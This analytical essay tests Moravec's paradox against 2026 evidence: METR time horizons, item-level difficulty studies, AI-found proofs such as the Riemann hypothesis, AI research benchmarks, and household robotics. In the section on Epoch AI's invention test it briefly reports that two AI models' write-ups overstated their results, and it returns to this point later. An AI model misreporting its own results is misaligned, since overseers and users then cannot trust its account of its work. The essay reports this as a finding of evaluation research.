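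The very wide range of task times partly explains that figure. If every task took an hour, human time could not explain any of the differences between them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a larger set of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that human time predicted difficulty well overall but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

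Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's results also depend on which people it times. On a small set of its own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers'.

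Critics have mostly attacked the choice of tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of them extremely unrealistic, partly because a computer can score them. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those in a changing environment. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. METR (2026) describes another selection effect, which is that it, like most benchmark developers, mainly creates tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two.

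The larger set still has too few long tasks. METR's last logged update, in May 2026, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took the figures from METR's data, gives the model's horizon as about 17.4 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. METR warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

### Beyond software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. The leading models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR later estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

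Differences this large support the claim that the relationship does not hold across domains. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, yet quickly does other tasks that would take a person extremely long. But a large difference between domains is not necessarily a reversal. To show a reversal, researchers would have to establish that machines do best in the domains people find hardest, and METR did not compare the domains in this way.

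METR's comparison may also overstate how well human time predicts a model's success within a domain, because METR excluded benchmarks from its main analysis when the relationship was too weak to give a meaningful time horizon. Human time predicted success strongly in competitive programming. But the length of a video barely predicted whether a model could answer questions about it, and the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Neither really measures how hard a task is for people, since a person can skip through an hour-long video to find one scene, and a job's price depends on more than the hours it takes.

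The relationship between task length and success is much weaker in office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on examples of more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what workers do. People with experience of each job estimated how long the task would take and judged whether a manager would accept the model's result without changes. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks estimated to take a person ten times as long. In roughly half of the job families, the researchers could not detect any effect of length.

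On the same scale as METR's results, doubling the time a task takes a human multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.08 in the office tasks, compared with 1.8 in software. METR's cut-off for excluding a benchmark was 1.28, so by its standard a time horizon for office work would mean very little.

The difference could have several causes. Workers estimated the times rather than measuring them, and random errors in those estimates would make the relationship look weaker. A long report may also contain more of the same work, without later parts depending on earlier ones as they do in a program. Mertens and colleagues also used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time, which excluded many of the tasks hardest for machines, including purely physical ones.

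### Comparing difficulty item by item

Other researchers have compared difficulty one question or small task at a time, mostly using text. Their results vary with how they measured difficulty for people.

When people and models attempted the same items, they usually struggled in the same places. *HUME* (2025) tested how well people and models judge relationships between texts, and found a correlation of 0.52 between their performance across 19 combinations of task and language. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) used sentences that readers tend to misinterpret at first, and found that the items hardest for people were more closely matched by the items hardest for models when the models were larger.

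*The Shared Word* (2026) used Dutch word puzzles, each with three human judgments. The model Aya Expanse 32B solved 47% of the puzzles where all three judgments were correct, but only 18% of those where all three were wrong. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles where all three were wrong. The researchers could not find a single cause for this, and thought Sol was better at generating and checking possible answers. As models improve, fewer items are hard for them, so a correlation with human difficulty becomes less informative.

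Researchers who used indirect measures of human difficulty found weaker relationships. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks to estimate how hard the questions were for machines. They compared these estimates with measures such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak or absent, and they were inconsistent. For example, the number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for the models in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between how hard 2,000 mathematics questions were for 35 models and how the questions were rated on a scale designed for human competitions.

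*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable link between how often human markers disagreed about pupils' answers and how badly models marked them. But markers may disagree because the marking scheme is vague, and school grade level mainly reflects when pupils study a topic. Neither measures how often people get a question wrong, so these weak results are poor evidence that difficulty for people and difficulty for models are unrelated.

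*CogToM* (2026) comes closest to the classic paradox. It tested whether models understand what other people perceive, believe and feel. On most kinds of task, models' accuracy roughly matched how often two human experts agreed on the answer. But on a group of tasks where the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, the models' average accuracy was only 30% to 80%.

Researchers can also compare effort, using how much a reasoning model writes before it answers and how long people take to respond. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes earlier work on seven kinds of reasoning, in which the correlations between these two measures ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. Longer questions can inflate these correlations because they take longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) accounted for question length and still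 found a relationship when people and models chose between explanations. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match when the task involved made-up words.

None of these studies found that questions people find hard are generally easy for models. That counts against the popular version within language tasks, but not for comparisons between language tasks and physical tasks such as laundry, because the studies only included items a language model could attempt. The claim about domains fits the evidence best so far, although the link between difficulty for people and difficulty for models within a domain ranges from very strong in software to barely detectable in some office work.

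### Designing a fair test

A fair test would start by choosing a population of tasks without considering what machines can do. The tasks adults spend their time on are a better choice than "all possible tasks", which will not work because anyone could add a thousand variations on tic-tac-toe and change the correlation. Researchers could contact a random sample of people at random moments and record what each was doing. This would capture tasks like rinsing a cup or finding a light switch, which lists of job tasks omit.

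Existing samples, such as the O*NET tasks and GDPval, cover only work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes GDPval as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A sample of daily activities, though, would contain few tasks that everyone fails. The researchers would need to add a second random sample of things people attempt and usually fail at, perhaps drawn from research proposals and business plans. Otherwise the hard-for-both group would be nearly empty, and the correlation would look more negative than it is.

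They would also need a rule for where one task ends and the next begins. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit that nobody could easily divide among several workers. By that rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The same panel should then attempt the tasks, with their time, success rate and reported effort recorded separately. Combining these into one score would hide disagreements between the measures. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* doubts that time alone is enough to compare digging a canal across Mexico with persuading a head of state to end a war.

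Measuring how difficult a task is for machines is harder. Today's best system would always succeed at many tasks and always fail at many others, so its success rate would not distinguish between tasks within each group. A better measure would be the cost of building the cheapest system that matches the panel. Engineers would need a fixed budget for every task, including those nobody had tried to automate, so that neglected tasks were not mistaken for difficult ones. Tasks that remained unsolved would count as costing more than the budget.

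The researchers should report the correlation within each domain, between the averages of different domains, and across the whole sample. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on the whole-sample correlation would be about 0.1 either way. With only ten domains, the margin on the correlation between domain averages would be about 0.6, too wide to distinguish a moderate negative relationship from none. Testing the popular version therefore requires many domains, and adding more programming tasks would not help.

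Narayanan complains that the paradox has no predictive power. As a final step, the researchers could test this by publishing two rankings of the unsolved tasks before anyone attempts them again, one starting with the tasks people find hardest and the other with those they find easiest. They could then see which ranking better matched the order in which machines learned the tasks.

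## How far reasoning carries: mathematics and research

Without such a test, the best check is to compare predictions with what happened. Mathematics and research suit this well because several people made predictions about both shortly before AI became much better at mathematics.

### Two forecasts with different reasons

In December 2024, Erdil listed the work he expected AI to automate early, in order but without dates. The abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, including AI research, came first. Both his evolutionary argument and his variance rule supported this ranking. The only obstacle he saw was a shortage of good data, which he thought companies could overcome by paying people to write some and having models generate more. In 2025 he admitted that he had underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, but he also told Patel that April that no reasoning model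 had yet produced an interesting mathematical concept.

One of Erdil's colleagues made a similar forecast for different reasons in an early 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. This takes an enormous number of attempts, so it works best where answers are easy to check. A program called a proof assistant can check a formal proof automatically, and a model can write many proofs at once.

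The essay gave a 3 in 5 chance that AI would surpass the top mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. To count, an AI given any mathematical statement would have to prove or disprove it within 30 days more often than any individual mathematician could. The essay also predicted that reasoning models would not automate all of AI research in the next few years, because much of that work depends on experiments.

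Both arguments imply that machines should learn mathematics early, so success there cannot show which argument is better. They differ more about research. Judging which idea deserves a year's work is about as new a skill as proving theorems, and people seem to vary at it just as widely. Erdil's reasons therefore suggest that machines should learn it early too, whereas they should learn it late if what matters is how easily work can be checked.

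### Mathematics in 2026

By April 2026, mathematicians were using AI to do in a day what would once have taken weeks or months, but Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single result was a world-beating breakthrough. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than his guess allows.

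Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, although human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt called the AI's proof the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself.

Benchmark scores rose just as quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

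On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, put the number at 372 and gave most attention to a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as colouring the points of a network when each line between two points has a rule that allows exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it easily by picking a colour for one point, following the rules along the lines, and starting again with another colour if you reach a contradiction.

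Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few rules have to be broken. More precisely, he conjectured that for any small fraction ε, and with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some colouring obeys at least 1 − ε of the rules from those in which no colouring obeys more than ε of them. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems described earlier. The conjecture has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. A known method guarantees about 87.8% of that maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

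Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's paper that night. In messages that Aaronson published, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing down a solution so that a few random checks will reveal errors. The new code was different from the "long code" and "short code" that researchers already had. She called it "alien craziness", but thought there might still be a proof that used a more natural code.

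Other results in the release also went beyond routine extensions of known work. One was a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, using a completely different approach from the previous fastest method. Another settled a question in quantum computing that Aaronson helped to pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how unevenly prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error is never much larger than the square root of that number. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

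On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same output. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proved matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

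Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of another conjecture from the 1970s, VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, but there are shortcuts for calculating the determinant. The conjecture is that no comparable shortcuts exist for the permanent. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), both proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, and Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound.

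### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction or remark | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Erdil, 2024: AI will automate abstract mathematics early | Correct for proofs |
| Erdil's earlier view of the speed in mathematics | Too slow, as he said in 2025 |
| Erdil, April 2025: no interesting mathematical concept so far | Out of date by October 2026 |
| Epoch AI, early 2025: 3 in 5 chance that AI beats top mathematicians at proofs by the end of 2027 | Looks likely, but nobody has run the comparison |
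| Epoch AI, early 2025: reasoning models will not automate all of AI research in the next few years | Correct so far |
| Forecasters, November 2026: the Riemann hypothesis will fall in about 2035 | Nine years too late |

The last row comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about advanced AI for decades. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that forecasters were still predicting 2035 a week before the proof. Other forecasters therefore misjudged speed in the same direction as Erdil.

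Erdil's remark about concepts described the models of early 2025, so later results cannot show that it was wrong at the time. They do show that, within 18 months, newer models had whatever the earlier ones lacked. Whether the new code is an interesting concept is still debatable. Mathematicians usually decide this by using an idea elsewhere, and Aaronson wrote in October that hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs yet.

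The theorem-proving forecast is hard to score because it concerned arbitrary statements, whereas the companies published the problems their models had solved. Without knowing how many problems the models attempted, we cannot calculate a success rate, so publicity is a problem here too. With earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection, because it was the problem people had most often named in advance.

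### What the proofs left to people

People had posed all of the famous problems, and they guided some of the work, including the work on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous result. In Alpöge's account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Such guidance was not always necessary. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

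The models were much worse at explaining their proofs than at finding them. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI. The paper cited earlier work without saying why it applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant. Alpöge published no paper, and said written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Aaronson expects it will take years to extract the ideas.

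Any competent mathematician can write a readable paper, but few could prove either theorem, so this looks like Moravec's paradox within a single profession. A simpler explanation may be that a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether anyone can follow it, so training against one does not reward clarity. The models may also be better at explaining than the papers suggest. When Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra to state two key claims properly, it assembled them from passages scattered throughout the paper.

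### Four measurements of research

Research also involves deciding what to try, running experiments and judging whether the results mean anything. Most of the measurements concern AI research, partly because AI companies study their own staff and partly because automating it might speed up everything else.

In September 2026, OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that it had an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), in November, estimated how often its coding agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives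 these figures:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the time a task takes a human multiplied the agents' odds of failure by about 1.6, close to the 1.8 for METR's software tasks. The type of task mattered much more. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The odds of failure were about 11 times as high for the second type, as one would expect from about five doublings of that time.

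These figures cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers probably learn what the agents are good at, which would raise the success rate, but they may also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would lower it. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how much of a researcher's whole job the agents could do.

A test by Epoch AI came closer to a complete research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

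GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gave, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their attempts did not test whether they could invent a method themselves.

The comparison was hard on the models in one respect, because Owen and Bye measured them against a method good enough to publish. Most ideas that human researchers try never get that far, and those failures are missing from the literature, like the punctual arrivals in the invented firm. To find out whether 15% is a poor result, Epoch AI would need to give several human researchers the same problem, budget and time. The comparison also covers only one problem, and models might do better or worse at inventing other methods.

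Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) isolated judgement in *TASTE* by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and comparing their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) also reported that two other new models scored close to chance.

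With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best model's result in August was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the apparent decline by November may be noise. The gap between models and people is more convincing. But the labels record which proposals experts preferred. Nobody knows how many of those would have led to better research, so a model that disagreed with the experts could occasionally be right.

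Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which is mostly research about AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks, including the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability. None of the six met the standard expected of an employee.

Progress has continued, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

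### Easy, checkable or merely later?

The difference between proofs and research has three possible interpretations: reasoning itself is easy for machines, only reasoning that can be checked with little effort is easy for them, or they will learn the rest in the same way but later.

Moravec's claim that reasoning is "much easier than perceiving and acting" looks more plausible after 2026 than it did before. A machine can now prove the Unique Games Conjecture, while robots still struggle with laundry. But GPT-6.2 Astra was not good at ranking two research proposals, a task that takes reasoning but no perception or physical action. That would be surprising if reasoning in general were easy for machines. Choosing between proposals may depend more on experience than on reasoning, but if we stop calling a task "reasoning" whenever a machine fails at it, no result could count against Moravec's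 claim.

The importance of checking explains more of the results. The models became strongest in mathematics, where Lean can easily check a proof of any length. They did little better than guessing at which of two proposals was better, which no program can check. The overstated write-ups also fit this pattern, because nothing automatically rejected a claim to have found a good training method the way Lean would have rejected a proof that did not work.

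Epoch AI's invention test shows that the resources needed to check a result matter, as well as whether it can be checked at all. The test's result was a number, so it was clear whether a method worked. But an agent had to train a model to get each number, which limited how many attempts it could make. The early 2025 essay had predicted difficulty with AI research for this reason. Erdil's list did not separate research by how many resources checking takes, although his mention of a data shortage suggests that he saw part of the problem.

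OpenAI's figures fit the explanation less well. Agents did badly on code that serves models, even though such code can be run and timed and so should be fairly easy to check. They did well at deciding whether a training run is going wrong, which sounds more like a matter of judgement. Monitoring runs may be easier for people as well as machines, in which case performance depends on how hard a task is as well as how easy it is to check.

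OpenAI's figures are also the best evidence that the rest will merely come later. In seven months, the agents' odds of completing a two-to-four-hour task nearly tripled. If the odds rose by the same factor again, the agents would complete about 71% of such tasks by May 2027. AI's earlier progress in mathematics also supports this view. In July 2025, AI scored 5% on FrontierMath's hardest problems, and anyone who had judged it by that score would have been badly wrong about the following year.

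However, "later" can't be tested without a date, and TASTE results show no sign of the same improvement. If judgement is only lagging behind, new models should start to clearly beat guessing on tests like TASTE even if nobody finds a better way to score proposals during training. If easy checking is essential, their scores should stay low until somebody finds one. The rerun came three months after the original test, which is too soon to tell which explanation is right.

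For now, the evidence favours the view that machines first learn reasoning that is easy to check and learn other reasoning more slowly. It does not support a fixed boundary between the two, because developers can make tasks easier to check, as mathematicians did when they translated their definitions into Lean. The early 2025 essay suggested that a model might also learn from another model's judgement where good work is easy to recognise, citing Paul Grice's 1975 paper on conversation, which philosophers widely consider strong although nobody can prove it correct. TASTE suggests that models cannot yet recognise good research proposals that easily.

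### Is there one skill called reasoning?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), Narayanan suggested that there may be no single general skill called reasoning. He argued that researchers who believed in one saw AI succeed at chess and other closed domains and wrongly expected it to succeed at science, running a company or even running a government. His example was IBM's Watson, which did extremely well in narrow demonstrations but failed in real settings.

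If he is right, a model could be excellent at proofs and poor at other things we call reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be such a model. In the month it scored below chance on TASTE, three computer scientists credited it with the main ideas behind a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades, as Aaronson noted. But the two tasks come from different fields. A brilliant designer of algorithms might also be bad at choosing between AI safety research proposals, and we would not conclude that the person lacked a general ability to reason.

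Epoch AI's invention test avoids part of that difficulty because it stays within machine learning. Models already do much of the programming that machine learning research requires, and they can improve a system when given a number to increase. But in the test, they fell far short of the human method when they had to find a new idea themselves. This is better evidence that carrying out research and inventing methods are separate abilities in machines, though it rests on one problem and two models.

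The mathematical results count against a stronger form of Narayanan's claim, that machines reason well only in narrow fields with fixed rules. Mathematics has fixed rules but is a broad field. The October release alone covered algorithms, quantum computing and approximation theory. Torres cites Quanta's report, in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the Riemann proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A machine that can do all this has a more general ability than skill at chess.

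Narayanan also wrote that much of his work rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. That idea is no longer tenable in mathematics. His doubts about law and medicine may still be justified, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not provide a quick way to score legal arguments or any missing facts about disease.

To find out how closely these abilities are linked, researchers would need to give many models and people from one field the same tasks in proof, invention and judgement within that field. Mathematics would be a good place to start. Mathematicians could rank open problems by how much a solution would teach them, and the models could try to predict the ranking before attempting the proofs.

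## Physical work: the standard example of a hard easy task

In 2026 robots could outrun the fastest people, but nobody could rely on one to open an unfamiliar door. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that in April a humanoid robot finished a Beijing half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record, although it had a premapped course and a crew of handlers. In August another ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record. The previous year's best robot had needed more than 20 seconds, according to Understanding AI (2026). Most of the August sprinters then crashed into the padded wall at the end of the track, and one caught fire, according to Scientific American.

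Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked two leading robot builders in March whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, said "I don't think it's totally solved." The robots could probably manage a particular door, but they could not yet be relied on to manage any door.

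### Why a backflip is easier than a door

Robots learn to run and do backflips mostly by reinforcement learning in simulation, and developers then copy the trained network to a real robot. The simulation only has to model the robot and the ground accurately, and the ground "doesn't do anything", as Brian Machado, who runs the company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI.

A door moves and pushes back when a robot opens it. Benjie Holson explains in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that the robot has to grip and twist the handle quite hard, but will lose its grip if it pulls hard in any direction other than along the door's arc. If the door closes itself, the robot must also block it with another limb or get through quickly. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, said in Gordon (2025), *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, that people climbing stairs or picking up a bottle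 continuously use their eyes to correct their movements.

Contact also means that small errors in position can produce large forces. Roboticists have long known how to program an arm to behave as if it had a spring and a shock absorber attached. The force it applies is then roughly the stiffness of the spring multiplied by the error in position. If an arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre misjudges the position of a glass by one centimetre, it presses with 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram sack. At 200 newtons per metre it presses with only two. But a soft arm is bad at holding a precise position, so the right stiffness depends on the task and even on the direction. An arm writing on a whiteboard should be soft towards the board and stiff along it. Kuindersma told Quanta that the classical methods need a lot of advance knowledge about the robot, the task and the surroundings,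 so they work in a factory but not in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Robots can avoid much of this problem by moving slowly, which is partly why Atlas, which otherwise moves fluidly, slows down when it has to pick up a car part.

Home robots also have to cope with variation. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, considers this a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity, because a robot has to know to lift a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge even when it has never seen either one before and both are in a pile of dirty dishes. Home robots must also be reliable. A robot that does ten chores a day and succeeds at 90% of them will fail once a day on average. At 99%, it will fail once every ten days on average, which an owner might tolerate if the failure is a badly folded towel and not a broken window.

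### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed for Epoch AI how well the best robot of any shape could do 14 tasks without human control. They placed each task at one of five stages. At the first, "early research", robots had shown only fragments of the task. At "significant limits", they had shown individual skills under severe constraints. At "validated in lab", they had shown most of the required abilities fairly reliably. The last two stages are pilot and production deployment.

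| Task | Stage | Reliability | Speed compared with a person, or actual speed | Transfer to new settings or objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | 100% with four rigid plugs in the open; full task untried | 27 seconds per plug | Not shown |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | One robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws | Not given | Not shown |
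| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | 83% at threading shoelaces | 3 to 5 times slower | Not shown |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | 95% over one hour | 4 times slower | Not shown |
| Pick and place varied goods | Production | Over 99% | Close to human | Thousands of object types, in warehouses |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | Not shown |
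| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills, and water on the leaves | Up to 2 times slower | Not shown |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot did the whole task | 40% slower at best with a dishwasher | Some wiping and storing in new homes |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | Operators took over in many unusual cases | 10 times slower | Not shown |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for items like jeans | 5 times slower for towels, 10 or more for jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
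| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often failed at the first try | Slow; videos sped up as much as tenfold | New homes and items |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Probably high | 4 km/h or less for similar robots carrying goods | Largely untested |
| Deliver food | Pilot | High, though wheeled robots sometimes got stuck | 7 km/h on wheels, faster by air | Small zones in a few cities |
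| Inspect things underwater | Production | Probably well above 99% | 1.5 knots | Uncontrolled waters |

Three of the four tasks in commercial use are navigation. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. The fourth is warehouse picking, where companies can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan handles books, bottles and bags of sweets, but it works in an area closed to people and calls for help with items it can't manage.

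Price is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The researchers thought that a robot costing about $20,000 could find a large market if it folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability. 1X already sold its Neo at that price, but Neo did not appear to be acting on its own when shown watering plants. Figure's humanoid got better results but cost $130,000.

They also argue that speed matters less than transfer, because a slow robot can work 20 hours a day. But those hours only make up for being 2.5 times slower than a person on an eight-hour shift, and several of the robots in the table were slower than that. The argument is stronger for homes, where the owner can go out while the robot works.

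If anything, the ratings fit the earlier suggestion that, within a domain, tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines. Picking things up and putting them down came first, while cooking and furniture assembly, which take people the most planning, came last. But these 14 ratings can't settle the matter, because Rivière and Denain chose the tasks partly by whether there was enough evidence to judge them.

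### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025, Holson published a list of 15 everyday tasks that he expected existing methods to fail at. In the usual method, a person remotely controls a robot while it repeats a short activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. Holson noted that this gives the robot no sense of touch, little information about force, limited control of its fingers and an accuracy of perhaps one to three centimetres. Folding towels is possible within these limits, but using a key seemed to require touch, information about force, finer finger control and greater accuracy.

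Holson sorted the tasks into five events with bronze, silver and gold medals. To win, a general-purpose robot had to do the task on its own in an unedited video, taking no more than ten times as long as he did. He thought it might be a year or 18 months before robots could do most of the hardest tasks.

Robots completed most of the tasks on the list within three and a half months. Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that its robots had gone through a self-closing door, turned a sock inside out, unlocked a lock, made a peanut butter sandwich, used a dog-waste bag and washed a greasy pan. They did ten of the tasks in all, or 11 counting an orange that one robot peeled with a tool, which was against the rules. Another task was to turn a dress shirt's sleeve the right way out and put the shirt on a hanger. The company said this was physically impossible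 for its robot because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and got 72% of the way through a task. They usually took four to ten times as long as a person, according to Understanding AI. A medal requires only one good video, so a robot that fails about half the time can still win. The company deserves credit for publishing the failure rate.

Most tasks needed less than nine hours of recordings. The sock task took 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours. The company started with a model it had already trained on many other robot tasks, then trained it further on each new task. When it gave an ordinary vision and language model the same further training, that model completed none of the tasks and got only 9% of the way through them. The earlier training on other physical tasks therefore accounted for most of the success.

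Holson had explained in advance why the tasks should be hard, which makes this a better test than most examples of Moravec's paradox. He had thought that spreading peanut butter required force feedback and that turning a sock required many fingers, but the robots used cameras and simple pincers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

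A few tasks remained unsolved, though one may have been solved since. In April 2026, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that a Chinese company's robot had peeled an orange by hand, but it gave no success rate.

In January, Holson had set a second round of tasks, described in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several require speed, such as catching an egg or hammering a nail, and others take longer, such as taking out the rubbish or putting a cover on a duvet. By about the start of September, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of the new tasks.

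### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

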